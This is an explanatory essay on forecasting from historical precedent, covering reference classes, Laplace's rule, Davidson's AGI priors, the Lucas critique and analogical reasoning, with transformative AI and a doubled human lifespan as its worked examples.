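# Reasoning from historical precedent when a technology changes a basic parameter of human life

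## What it means to argue from precedent

In forecasting, arguing from precedent means using the past as evidence about what a new technology will do. A precedent may be a single case, such as the arrival of electric motors in factories, or a trend across many cases, such as the long rise in life expectancy. Most technology forecasts rely on one or the other. The method runs into difficulty when the new technology changes something that stayed the same in all the earlier cases. A treatment that slowed human ageing enough to double the lifespan would do this, and so would transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

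In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Among the results he lists a doubling of the human lifespan. He grants that this might seem radical, but writes that life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 over the twentieth century, so a second doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". He also grants that medicine would have to get there by other means, since the twentieth century mostly prevented early deaths from disease and the next doubling would require slowing ageing itself. Deciding whether his argument holds despite this difference takes some demographic detail. But its form is common. Amodei finds a regularity in a historical record and extends it to a case where the causes are different.

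The argument also conflates life expectancy at birth with lifespan. Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which a group of newborns would die under given death rates, so child deaths lower it sharply. If half of a group die at 2 and the other half at 70, life expectancy at birth is 36, though nobody in the group dies at that age. Lifespan is roughly the age at which people who survive to adulthood typically die. For most of history, about half of all children died before 15 (the blog Economics from the Top Down, 2026). Life expectancy at birth rose sharply once most children survived, but the years left to a person who reaches 100 hardly changed.

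### The outside view and the inside view

Suppose a city's engineers estimate the cost of a new bridge from its plans. They add up the steel, piles and labour, which come to £100 million, and then add a customary 10 per cent for surprises. They have taken the inside view, which means forecasting from the particulars of the case.

Someone else at city hall puts the plans aside and asks how the final costs of earlier bridges compared with their estimates. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), prepared for the British transport ministry, gives figures for 117 bridges and tunnels from 1927 to 2016. Seven in ten cost more than estimated. The median overrun was 20 per cent and the mean 28 per cent, and one project in five overran by more than 62 per cent. On that record, the city should expect to pay about £120 million,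 and should set aside £162 million for a four-in-five chance of staying within budget.

This is called the outside view, or reference class forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups the new case with, here the 117 bridges and tunnels. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class, so the base rate of going over budget is seven in ten.

A forecast that ignores a project's plans can beat one that uses them. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, gave the explanation that most later writers repeat. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Planners leave out each mishap because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large. With ten independent hazards at 10 per cent each, the chance of escaping all ten is about 35 per cent. The overruns of past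 projects already include the effects of strikes and storms, so the forecaster does not have to think of them.

The two psychologists wrote that report for the research agency of the US Defense Department and called the two approaches "internal" and "external"; the present names came later. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces overoptimistic forecasts to an inside view that ties predictions to plans and scenarios. The story that made the distinction famous predates all these papers. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making in the 1970s. Its members privately guessed that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that he could think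 of none that had finished in under seven years. Minutes earlier, his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on comparable teams a fluke and rests his case for the outside view on more general grounds.

Kahneman and Tversky never proposed throwing the particulars away. In their procedure an expert starts from the average of the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate of the case at hand, and then moves from the average towards the estimate only as far as the expert's record of prediction justifies:

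forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Kahneman and Tversky's example is a publisher who thinks a novel will sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher's ρ is 0.6, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. The forecast always falls between the average and the publisher's estimate. As Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged, a forecaster who uses this method will hardly ever predict an outcome more extreme than any on record.

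The term "outside view" has since spread well past this procedure. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed what people who discuss AI use it to mean, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he met involved a reference class, and he complained that the other methods get undeserved credibility from the success of reference classes. His complaint applies to the lifespan argument, because Amodei is extending a trend. A trend through one century is much weaker evidence than 117 finished bridges. It is still a precedent, and it may be a good one, but the success of the bridge method is not evidence for it.

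A first-principles forecast is built from the causes and constraints at work rather than from the record of similar cases. Amodei also makes one in the same essay. To estimate how much AI could speed up biology, he asks what holds biology back. Processes in cells and animals run at their own speed, good data are scarce, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a very small number of talented people make the important discoveries. More talent would relieve the last constraint but only partly relieve the others, so he estimates a tenfold speed-up and doubts a hundredfold one. The core of this estimate doesn't rely on past cases, although he uses past discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, to argue that talent was the scarce resource.

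### Basic parameters

Ordinary variables affect outcomes and differ from one past case to the next. Bridges, for example, differ in length, in the ground under them and in the price of steel, and a large enough record shows how each affects cost. A basic parameter also affects outcomes, but it stayed nearly the same in all the past cases, so the record doesn't show what happens when it changes substantially.

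Suppose a merchant lives in a country where letters travel by horse at 150 kilometres a day. News from a town 300 kilometres away reaches him after two days, and news from 600 kilometres away after four. From decades of ledgers, he derives a rule of one day's delay for every 150 kilometres. When he starts trading with a town 900 kilometres away, farther than any in his books, the rule correctly predicts a delay of six days. Then a telegraph line opens, and news from the town arrives within the hour.

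The ledgers covered many distances but only one speed. The merchant could safely go beyond his data on distance because it was an ordinary variable. Speed was a basic parameter, and another century of ledgers would not have helped him predict what would happen when it changed. Knowing why his rule held, namely that delay is distance divided by speed, would have let him calculate the delay at the new speed. He still could not have predicted how faster news would affect prices or merchants.

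For a doubled lifespan, the parameter is the rate of ageing, or how fast the yearly risk of death rises with adult age. Medicine, sewers and vaccines removed many causes of early death, but doubling the lifespan would require changing how adults grow frailer with age.

Transformative AI would change a basic parameter of human life, the dependence of thinking work on the number of people. Through every earlier wave of technology, people did the inventing, designing, managing and deciding. Machines took over parts of this work, especially arithmetic, but a society that wanted much more of it had to raise and train more people, which takes decades. The AI that Amodei describes would run as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. The amount of thinking work a society could do would then depend on how many chips and power stations it could build.

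Whether a quantity counts as a parameter depends on which cases a forecaster examines. The rate of ageing barely varies across the human past, but it varies enormously across species, and Amodei mentions turtles that live 200 years. A forecaster can therefore treat a parameter as a variable by widening the reference class, but in this case that means drawing conclusions about people from evidence about other animals.

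### Whether, how fast, and what follows

People use the past to answer three different questions, often at once, and Amodei's essay contains an example of each. The first is whether the change will come at all. For lifespan, he answers with the trend in life expectancy. The second is how fast a technology will spread through society after its invention, which is called diffusion. He observes that medicine has an unusually good record here. Drugs are slow to develop, but doctors and patients generally take up the ones that work, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Nuclear power and supersonic flight also worked, but he says regulation or misplaced fear reduced their impact. The third question is what will follow once the change is here. If AI leaves most people with no economic role, he notes, civilisation has already come through the shifts from hunting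 to farming, farming to feudalism, and feudalism to industry.

These answers rest on separate bodies of evidence, so a change in a basic parameter need not invalidate all of them. If a pill slowed ageing, regulators would test it, insurers would negotiate over it and doctors would prescribe it much as they do other pills, so earlier medicines may be a fair guide to how it would spread. But no earlier medicine is a guide to careers or inheritance among people who live to 150.

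The separation is harder to keep with AI. AI is usually compared to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which find uses across most of the economy but need further inventions and reorganisation before they deliver most of their benefits. Reorganising a firm is itself thinking work, so far done by a limited number of managers and engineers. An AI that could do that work might shorten the delay that the history of electricity suggests. It would not shorten delays caused by law, habit or construction.

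### Two positions

The case for precedent starts with how badly people forecast without it. Kahneman and Lovallo found that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Knowing a case closely makes this worse, so the people building a new technology may be especially prone to it. Flyvbjerg turned the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases, into a working method for public projects. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he argues that it helps most with ventures their planners have never attempted, because optimism is highest there. The outside view will miss some real exceptions, but Kahneman and Tversky reply that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch them will also predict many that never happen. A trend can also continue when the mechanism behind it changes. Amodei defends his extrapolation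 by saying that any smooth trend in something complex is a sum of very dissimilar parts. Someone at an earlier point on the curve might have been right to object that the next gain would need a different kind of medicine, and the curve might still have kept rising.

The sceptics reply that a record is evidence only about the conditions under which it was made. Kokotajlo opens his essay with someone's remark that nobody has ever seen an AI "takeoff", a rapid rise of AI to and beyond human ability, so any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. He thinks this is exactly backwards, because the outside view would be useful if there had been many takeoffs to count. Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the method, gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as a problem with so little relevant history that an expert must rely on the particulars alone. They also noticed that experts often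 limit their expertise to normal conditions and say that otherwise "all bets are off". Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. The sceptics' claim is narrower than the familiar protest that this time is different, because they have to name the quantity that has changed and show that the old outcomes depended on it. The merchant could have done both on the day the telegraph opened. For ageing and for AI, most of the disagreement is about whether the old outcomes depended on the quantity that has changed.

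A forecaster who takes both positions seriously can start by choosing the past cases and stating which others were eligible. The next step is to check whether the outcomes of the chosen cases depended on anything the new technology changes. If they did, the forecaster separates the precedent into its causes, identifies which can still operate, and reasons from causes and constraints about whatever the record doesn't cover. The last step is to combine the two forecasts, weighting each by how well forecasts of its kind have done before.

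## Choosing a reference class

A treatment that doubled the human lifespan would belong to more than one class of past events. It would continue the twentieth century's gains in life expectancy, but it would also fulfil a promise of very long life, which people have made since antiquity and never kept. Two forecasters could therefore read the record accurately and still disagree, because one who counts the gains will expect more of them, while one who counts the promises will expect another failure.

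An event can belong to several classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn wrote about it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century. Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it arises for all the main theories of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

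Different reference classes can give very different answers, as in a puzzle about a rodeo that Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Of all the people at the rodeo, 99 per cent got in without paying, but only 10 per cent of the former Boy Scouts there and 33 per cent of the Canadians did. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo, and the puzzle is to estimate how likely it is that he got in without paying.

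Using the narrowest class that fits Alfred doesn't solve the problem, because he is the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo and so the class includes nobody else to learn from. The next narrowest classes are the scouts and the Canadians, and neither contains the other. We can use statistics to find the rate within each class, but not to decide which class should count for Alfred. It would help to know why scouts pay, but that is a question about causes.

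The reference class problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose two hospital models seem equally accurate but give thousands of patients very different chances of returning within 12 weeks. The hospital can treat those patients as a reference class, track how many return, and correct the model whose predictions were further off on average. Roth and Tolbert argue that, for this reason, two equally well-supported models can't keep disagreeing sharply about a large share of a population. Forecasters can't correct a forecast of transformative AI this way, because there will be at most one first arrival to check it against.

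### The classes people have proposed for AI

Writers on AI have proposed at least seven reference classes. taw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, classed belief in the "Singularity", a supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control, with beliefs in the coming of a new world. By taw's count, those beliefs have never come true. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) contrasted this class with a rival one from the economist Robin Hanson, who counts about four past jumps in the rate of growth. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to improve itself rapidly, said that if he had to choose a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design.

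Economists tend to class AI as a general-purpose technology, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell instead compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. Building on the work of Cosma Shalizi, he calls all three "social technologies", meaning large impersonal systems that process information for people who could not handle it alone. He also quotes the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who compared people faced with a superhuman machine to rabbits and chimpanzees faced with people. The most quantitative proposal is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It treats AI as one of many ambitious goals that research fields have set themselves.

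| Class | Past cases | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world (taw) | Predictions such as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | No transformation |
| General-purpose technologies (many economists) | Electricity, computers | Large effects that arrive slowly, as firms and institutions adapt |
| Changes of growth era (Hanson) | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | A jump to an economy that doubles every week or two |
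| Ambitious research goals (Davidson) | Successful research programmes, which took a median of 75 years | A modest chance of success in any one decade |
| Social technologies (Farrell) | Markets, bureaucracies | A long upheaval in how people organise knowledge and power, with no date attached |
| Arrival of a more capable species (Vinge) | Humans among the other animals | Machines that don't remain tools |
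| New ways of designing things (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life, human intelligence | A change so large that forecasts of continuity look timid |

Some of these predictions are compatible because they answer different questions. Davidson's class bears on whether and when the change will come, general-purpose technologies on how fast it will spread, and markets and bureaucracies on what will follow. A forecaster could accept all three. But if taw's class is the right one, these questions hardly matter.

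But taw counted beliefs, and counting transformations gives a different result. Shalizi, whom Farrell quotes at length, wrote in 2010 that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. It brought technological growth that nobody could extrapolate, and it disoriented everyone who lived through it. On that reading, at least one new world has arrived, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A class of prophecies also tends to leave out successful predictions, since people seldom keep calling a prediction a prophecy after it has come true.

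taw's class does hold a warning about forecasters. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the doubling rate of coal output, predicted that the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini count him as a forerunner of the people who now expect a Singularity, and he extended an accelerating trend much as they do. His failure says little about whether AI can transform society, but it is some evidence about how well that kind of argument works.

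### Laplace's rule

Some forecasters try to avoid choosing a reference class by using only how many years people have tried without success. The standard method comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Assume that each year of effort has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is. Before the first attempt, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a run of n failures will continue for m more years, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The rest is the chance of success:

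chance of success within m more years = m / (n + m + 1)

AI research began as a field in 1956, at a meeting at Dartmouth College. If every year since then counts as a failure, n is 70 in 2026, and the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. Someone else might start counting in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Then n is 9 and the chance is 10/20, or 50 per cent. A third person could argue that people have tried to save themselves work since they first lived in towns, and start in 5000 BC, which gives a chance of about one in 700.

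The formula doesn't determine the starting year. Choosing one means deciding which past efforts were attempts at the same thing, which is the reference class problem again.

The rule also works poorly at the start of the record. With n at 0, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years, which few people would accept for any ambitious project. The estimate also changes with the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years, and 99 per cent if each lasts a month.

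### Semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to fix this fault while keeping Laplace's method. He wanted to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any thinking task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year how many researchers were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether they had built AGI. He then asked what this person should have believed about AGI in 2021.

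His main change was to replace the 50 per cent chance in the first year with a much smaller one, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the formula becomes

chance of success within m more years = m / (n + m + N − 1)

When N is 2, this is Laplace's rule. A larger N means the forecaster expected the job to be hard before anyone tried it. Being able to choose N also removes the problem of trial length, because a forecaster who switches from years to months can lower the first-trial chance to match.

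The reference classes come in when Davidson chooses N. He used four, and graded each for how much it could tell him.

| Class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
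| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He had the best data for the class he trusted least. The research group AI Impacts collected mathematical conjectures without picking them for difficulty, and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. For the class he thought most relevant, he compiled his own list of 11 research efforts. All of them succeeded, so he lowered his conservative estimate to allow for the failed fields the list leaves out. The transformative developments are closer to AGI in their effects, but he counted only two.

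Davidson checked his method against technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. He supposed that ten of them were potentially transformative. If his method gave each one a high chance of success, it would predict many transformations, but he expected fewer than one in the next ten years. So he capped the chance of success in the first year.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and 16 years remained until 2036. The central figure gives 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or 4.2 per cent. The ends of the range give 1.5 and 8.9 per cent.

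The starting date matters less in this model. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the central estimate only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. The change is small because someone who expected a hard problem learns little from a few decades of failure. Starting in 5000 BC still cuts the estimate to about 0.2 per cent, but that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3 per cent.

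He also tried measuring trials by effort instead of years, counting each percentage increase in researchers' total working time, or in the computing power behind the largest systems, as a new trial. Both quantities were growing fast, so there were more trials before 2036, and the central estimate rose to 8 per cent using researchers' time and 15 per cent using computing power. He then combined these versions, giving equal starting weight to time, researchers and computing power, and a tenth to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. This gave 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Less favourable assumptions gave 1 and 5 per cent for those dates, and more favourable ones gave 18 and 35 per cent. He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition.

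These figures are from 2021 and are now out of date. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do, and he listed this among the weaknesses of his framework. If we extend the calendar-year version to 2026 and count the intervening years as failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 per cent to 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. This is partly because fewer years remain, but the formula also ignores how greatly AI systems improved over those years. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people who would then add such evidence.

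### The quarrel over the outside view

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people were using reference classes to end arguments. One of them, taw, wanted to dismiss the Singularity out of hand because of its reference class. Hanson projected the next change of growth era from the earlier ones, then told readers to expect "excuses" for why the next jump would be an exception. Yudkowsky thought this warning made anyone who then discussed how a self-improving machine might work look vain as well as wrong.

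Yudkowsky accepted that a forecaster can sometimes rely on the record of past cases alone. Suppose a student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. The sensible prediction is one day early, and her reasons why this time is different deserve little weight. The past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and they probably all have the same causes. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after already drawing many.

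The outside view got its reputation from experiments on students and Christmas shoppers, where the past cases were similar to each other. Animal brains, farming and industry differ greatly from each other, and a machine that redesigns itself differs from all of them. The experiments therefore don't support the claim that Hanson's projection should stand without adjustment. Yudkowsky called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" and pointed out that people can find a class to explain any outcome afterwards. If one AI rapidly outgrows everything else, they can say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they can say that it resembled farming. If nothing happens, they can compare it to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel. He preferred to reason from causes and accept that the predictions would be weak and vague.

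Hanson replied under the post that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and could hardly be accused of stopping the conversation. He regarded inside and outside views as ends of a scale. Outside views sort cases by surface features that many people have found useful, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Hanson asked how well anyone had forecast with the concepts Yudkowsky favoured, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". The question was fair because someone who refuses to choose a reference class must still choose which causes matter, and may choose badly.

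Another reply to Yudkowsky, which doesn't depend on the details of AI, is that forecasters who may pick their own class, or reject every class as too dissimilar, can always escape a base rate they dislike. Hanson's example was the dotcom boom, when people said that the old rules didn't apply to the new economy. On the same forum, others recalled the fear of running out of coal in the 1890s and the food scares of the 1960s. Each fear had detailed evidence behind it, but someone who had looked only at earlier twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted that the economy would keep growing. Yudkowsky suspected that such examples were cherry-picked, but he was no less selective in offering nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing as cases where the record would have misled forecasters.

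Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. He reserved "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and used "analogy" when the sample is small or the similarity is loose. By that standard, most of the classes proposed for AI are analogies, because Hanson uses four cases, Yudkowsky uses two, and Vinge uses one species. Kokotajlo cited Davidson's classes as an example of true reference classes, though Davidson called all his arguments from them fairly weak.

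One reviewer thought Kokotajlo's proposal was too absolute. People also misuse the word "truth", the reviewer wrote, but nobody proposes to give it up, and it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Another reader still found the old labels useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version sensible but stood by his own. The two versions differ little in practice, because under either one a forecaster has to say which past cases the number comes from and how many there are.

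### Rival readings of technological history

Fisher and Severini suggest why informed people choose such different reference classes. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps differ less over the technology than over how to read its history. The camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress tends to speed up, hold steady or stall.

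The time span a forecaster considers strongly affects which cases they see. The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts his record at the Big Bang, fits the formation of life, brains and tools on a single accelerating curve, and places the Singularity in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years and expected them to be small. A record of billions of years includes several transformations, but the ordinary decades that make up most of anyone's experience are barely visible in it.

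Two people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Kurzweil took much of his data from Theodore Modis, who became one of his most persistent critics. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. Kurzweil thinks each new technology takes over from the last and the total keeps accelerating. Modis thinks the total also follows an S-curve and we are somewhere in its steep middle. Up to that point an S-curve looks much like an exponential curve, so it's hard to tell from their shared data who is right. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

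Fisher and Severini think that surveying experts doesn't avoid the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument and relied on surveys to estimate when machines would match people. But in the more recent survey, fewer than a third of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's own authors ran. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these respondents already held Kurzweil's view of history, and that Bostrom's readers therefore received that view as expert opinion.

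They conclude that such questions may never be fully answerable and that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof. The first conclusion seems too strong, because people do use history to make forecasts that can be proved wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has passed 90 per cent. Modis had called the figure notional, but people could still check it. Someone who expects AI to change little is also extending a pattern from the past, and so has the same burden of explaining why it should hold.

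A forecast about AGI can also change the outcome if people believe it, whereas estimating that a bridge project will overrun doesn't cause the overrun. If enough companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before the others do, and Fisher and Severini think this could help make the belief come true.

### Working rules

A forecaster arguing from precedent should write down the reference class, and the test for belonging to it, before working out the base rate. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the membership until the answer looks right. This is hard for AI because everyone already knows part of the answer. Davidson has acknowledged that his range for the first-year chance may have drifted downwards because he knew nobody had yet built AGI.

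Applying a reference class to other cases helps test it. Davidson, for example, asked how many transformations his method would predict if he applied it to every technology under development. taw's class does badly on such a test, because someone in 1750 could have used it to dismiss an accurate description of the next two centuries.

Using several reference classes guards against the faults of any one of them if the forecaster chose them for different reasons. Three lists of successful inventions, for example, all leave out the failures. A forecaster considering a doubled lifespan would do better to use past gains in life expectancy and past promises of long life than two versions of the life-expectancy trend, because the gains and the promises would mislead in opposite directions.

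The forecaster should then report the whole range of results. Davidson's 8 per cent came with a range from 1 to 18, mostly because of choices about classes and starting dates that could not be determined from the data. Laplace's rule gives anything from about 0.1 to 50 per cent for the ten years after 2026, depending on when the attempt is assumed to have begun. A starting date of 1956 gives 12 per cent, and someone who quotes only that figure should explain why they chose that date.

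## Testing whether a precedent carries over

After choosing past cases, a forecaster's next step is to check whether their outcomes depended on anything the new technology changes. Philosophers have studied the general question of when an analogy supports a prediction. Economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when a well-documented relation between inflation and unemployment shifted.

### When a likeness supports a prediction

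Someone arguing from analogy observes that two things are alike in some respects and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and, in several cases, having moons. He concluded that they might well support life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Susan Stebbing later found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill apparently rejected it because people knew so little about what else might matter. More similarities of the same sort would not have settled the question, since nobody had shown that moons or rotation have anything to do with life.

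Mary Hesse proposed a stricter method in 1966. She sorted the points of a comparison into known likenesses, known differences and open points, which include the prediction. For the argument to count, the known likenesses must include observable ones, and they must be causally connected to the predicted feature in the familiar case. The argument fails if a known difference removes a cause that was essential in that case. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. A fluid keeps its total quantity as it flows, but by the mid-nineteenth century Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Hesse considered that one difference enough to make the analogy unacceptable.

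Her demand for causes may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha's 2010 account therefore allows other connections, such as statistical or mathematical ones. He requires a clear connection between the shared properties and the predicted feature in the familiar case, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case.

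Franklin, however, was deciding what to test, and he ended his list by calling for the experiment. Nobody can run a trial of transformative AI before forecasting its effects. A correlation with no known cause is also the kind of evidence most likely to fail when a basic parameter changes, because nobody can tell whether it depended on that parameter. Hesse's stricter standard is therefore better for such forecasts.

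An analogy can mislead even when it rests on a causal connection. Sound and water waves both travel through a medium, and nineteenth-century physicists had good causal reasons to think that light waves did too. Einstein's theory of relativity later left little support for that supposed medium, the ether. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, uses such cases to argue that no general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, and that each good analogy rests on a particular fact about the world. For example, Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight. His inference needed only the fact that shadows form in the same way on the moon and the Earth, though the two differ in most respects. If Norton is right, a forecaster can use a list of questions to decide which facts to look for, but the inference still depends on those facts.

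### How a reliable relation can fail

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published nearly a century of British data in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists built versions of this pattern, called the Phillips curve, into their forecasting models, and simulations with those models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy, even if the models forecast the next few quarters well.

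Lucas began by asking why firms would produce more when prices rise. A seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. If her price goes up, customers may want more of what she makes, and then it pays to make more. But all prices may have risen together, in which case she has gained nothing. She can't tell which has happened, so she compares the rise with the inflation she expected and treats part of any surprise as a real gain. Averaged over all sellers, this gives

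output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

b is larger when surprises more often reflect demand for particular goods than general inflation. Lucas worked with output, and unemployment generally falls as output rises.

Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent for decades, that sellers expect 2 per cent, and that b is 0.5. In a year of 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend, and in a year of no inflation it is 1 per cent below. A statistician who can observe inflation and output, but not expectations, will find a rule that fits every year:

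output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The government now aims for 6 per cent inflation, because the rule predicts that this will raise output to 2 per cent above trend. It does so in the first year, since sellers still expect 2 per cent inflation. Once they expect 6 per cent, the surprise disappears and output returns to trend, but inflation stays at 6 per cent. The statistician's rule has become 0.5 × inflation − 3. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, sellers will attribute more of each surprise to general inflation, so b will fall and the slope will change as well.

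The statistician handled the data correctly, but the −1 in the first rule came from an expectation of 2 per cent that had never varied until the policy changed it. Lucas's general point, known as the Lucas critique, is that people base their choices on what they expect, so a relation fitted to their past behaviour holds only while they have reason to keep behaving that way. Similarly, records of when people retire and how much they save describe people who expected to live about as long as their parents.

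The error can be large. Lucas examined an estimate of how much firms would invest in response to a tax credit. The estimate assumed that firms would believe any change to the credit was permanent. If the credit was instead typically absent for five years and then available for one, firms would hurry to use it, and by his rough figures the effect would be about 4.5 times as large.

Lucas's argument is theoretical, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. He noted that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation of his day but had missed the "adverse" shift in the curve that followed. Keynesian economists, who had built many of the models, looked for such changes in behaviour and attributed most of the combined rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s to other causes. The decade is therefore weaker evidence for the critique than textbook accounts suggest,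 though the logic of the example doesn't depend on it.

Lucas also explained why the models' good record did not answer his criticism. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting them for recent errors. This works over a few quarters because behaviour usually changes slowly, but it doesn't show where the economy will settle under a different policy.

### Relations that survive more changes

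Some relations survive a change of regime. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain why some relations last and others don't. Someone could drive the car on a flat, dry road and measure exactly how fast it goes at each position of the accelerator. Those measurements would be good enough for driving the car, but they could fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and heat that govern the parts would still hold. Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A relation is more autonomous if it can survive more changes in the rest of the system.

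A relation built from others is never more autonomous than they are, and usually less, because it can fail when any of them does. The statistician's rule combined how sellers react to surprises with their habit of expecting 2 per cent inflation. The 6 per cent policy ended the habit but didn't change the reaction, so someone who knew the reaction could have calculated the result in advance.

Haavelmo also distinguished between a factor's potential and factual influence, which explains why basic parameters are easy to miss. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor moved and everything else stayed the same. Factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular record the factor accounts for. A basic parameter has a large potential influence but almost no factual influence, because it hardly moved during the period recorded. Analysts who study the record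 statistically will therefore tend to discard it as irrelevant. Haavelmo warned that economists who simplified their theories this way were discarding factors they would later need to explain a break in the pattern.

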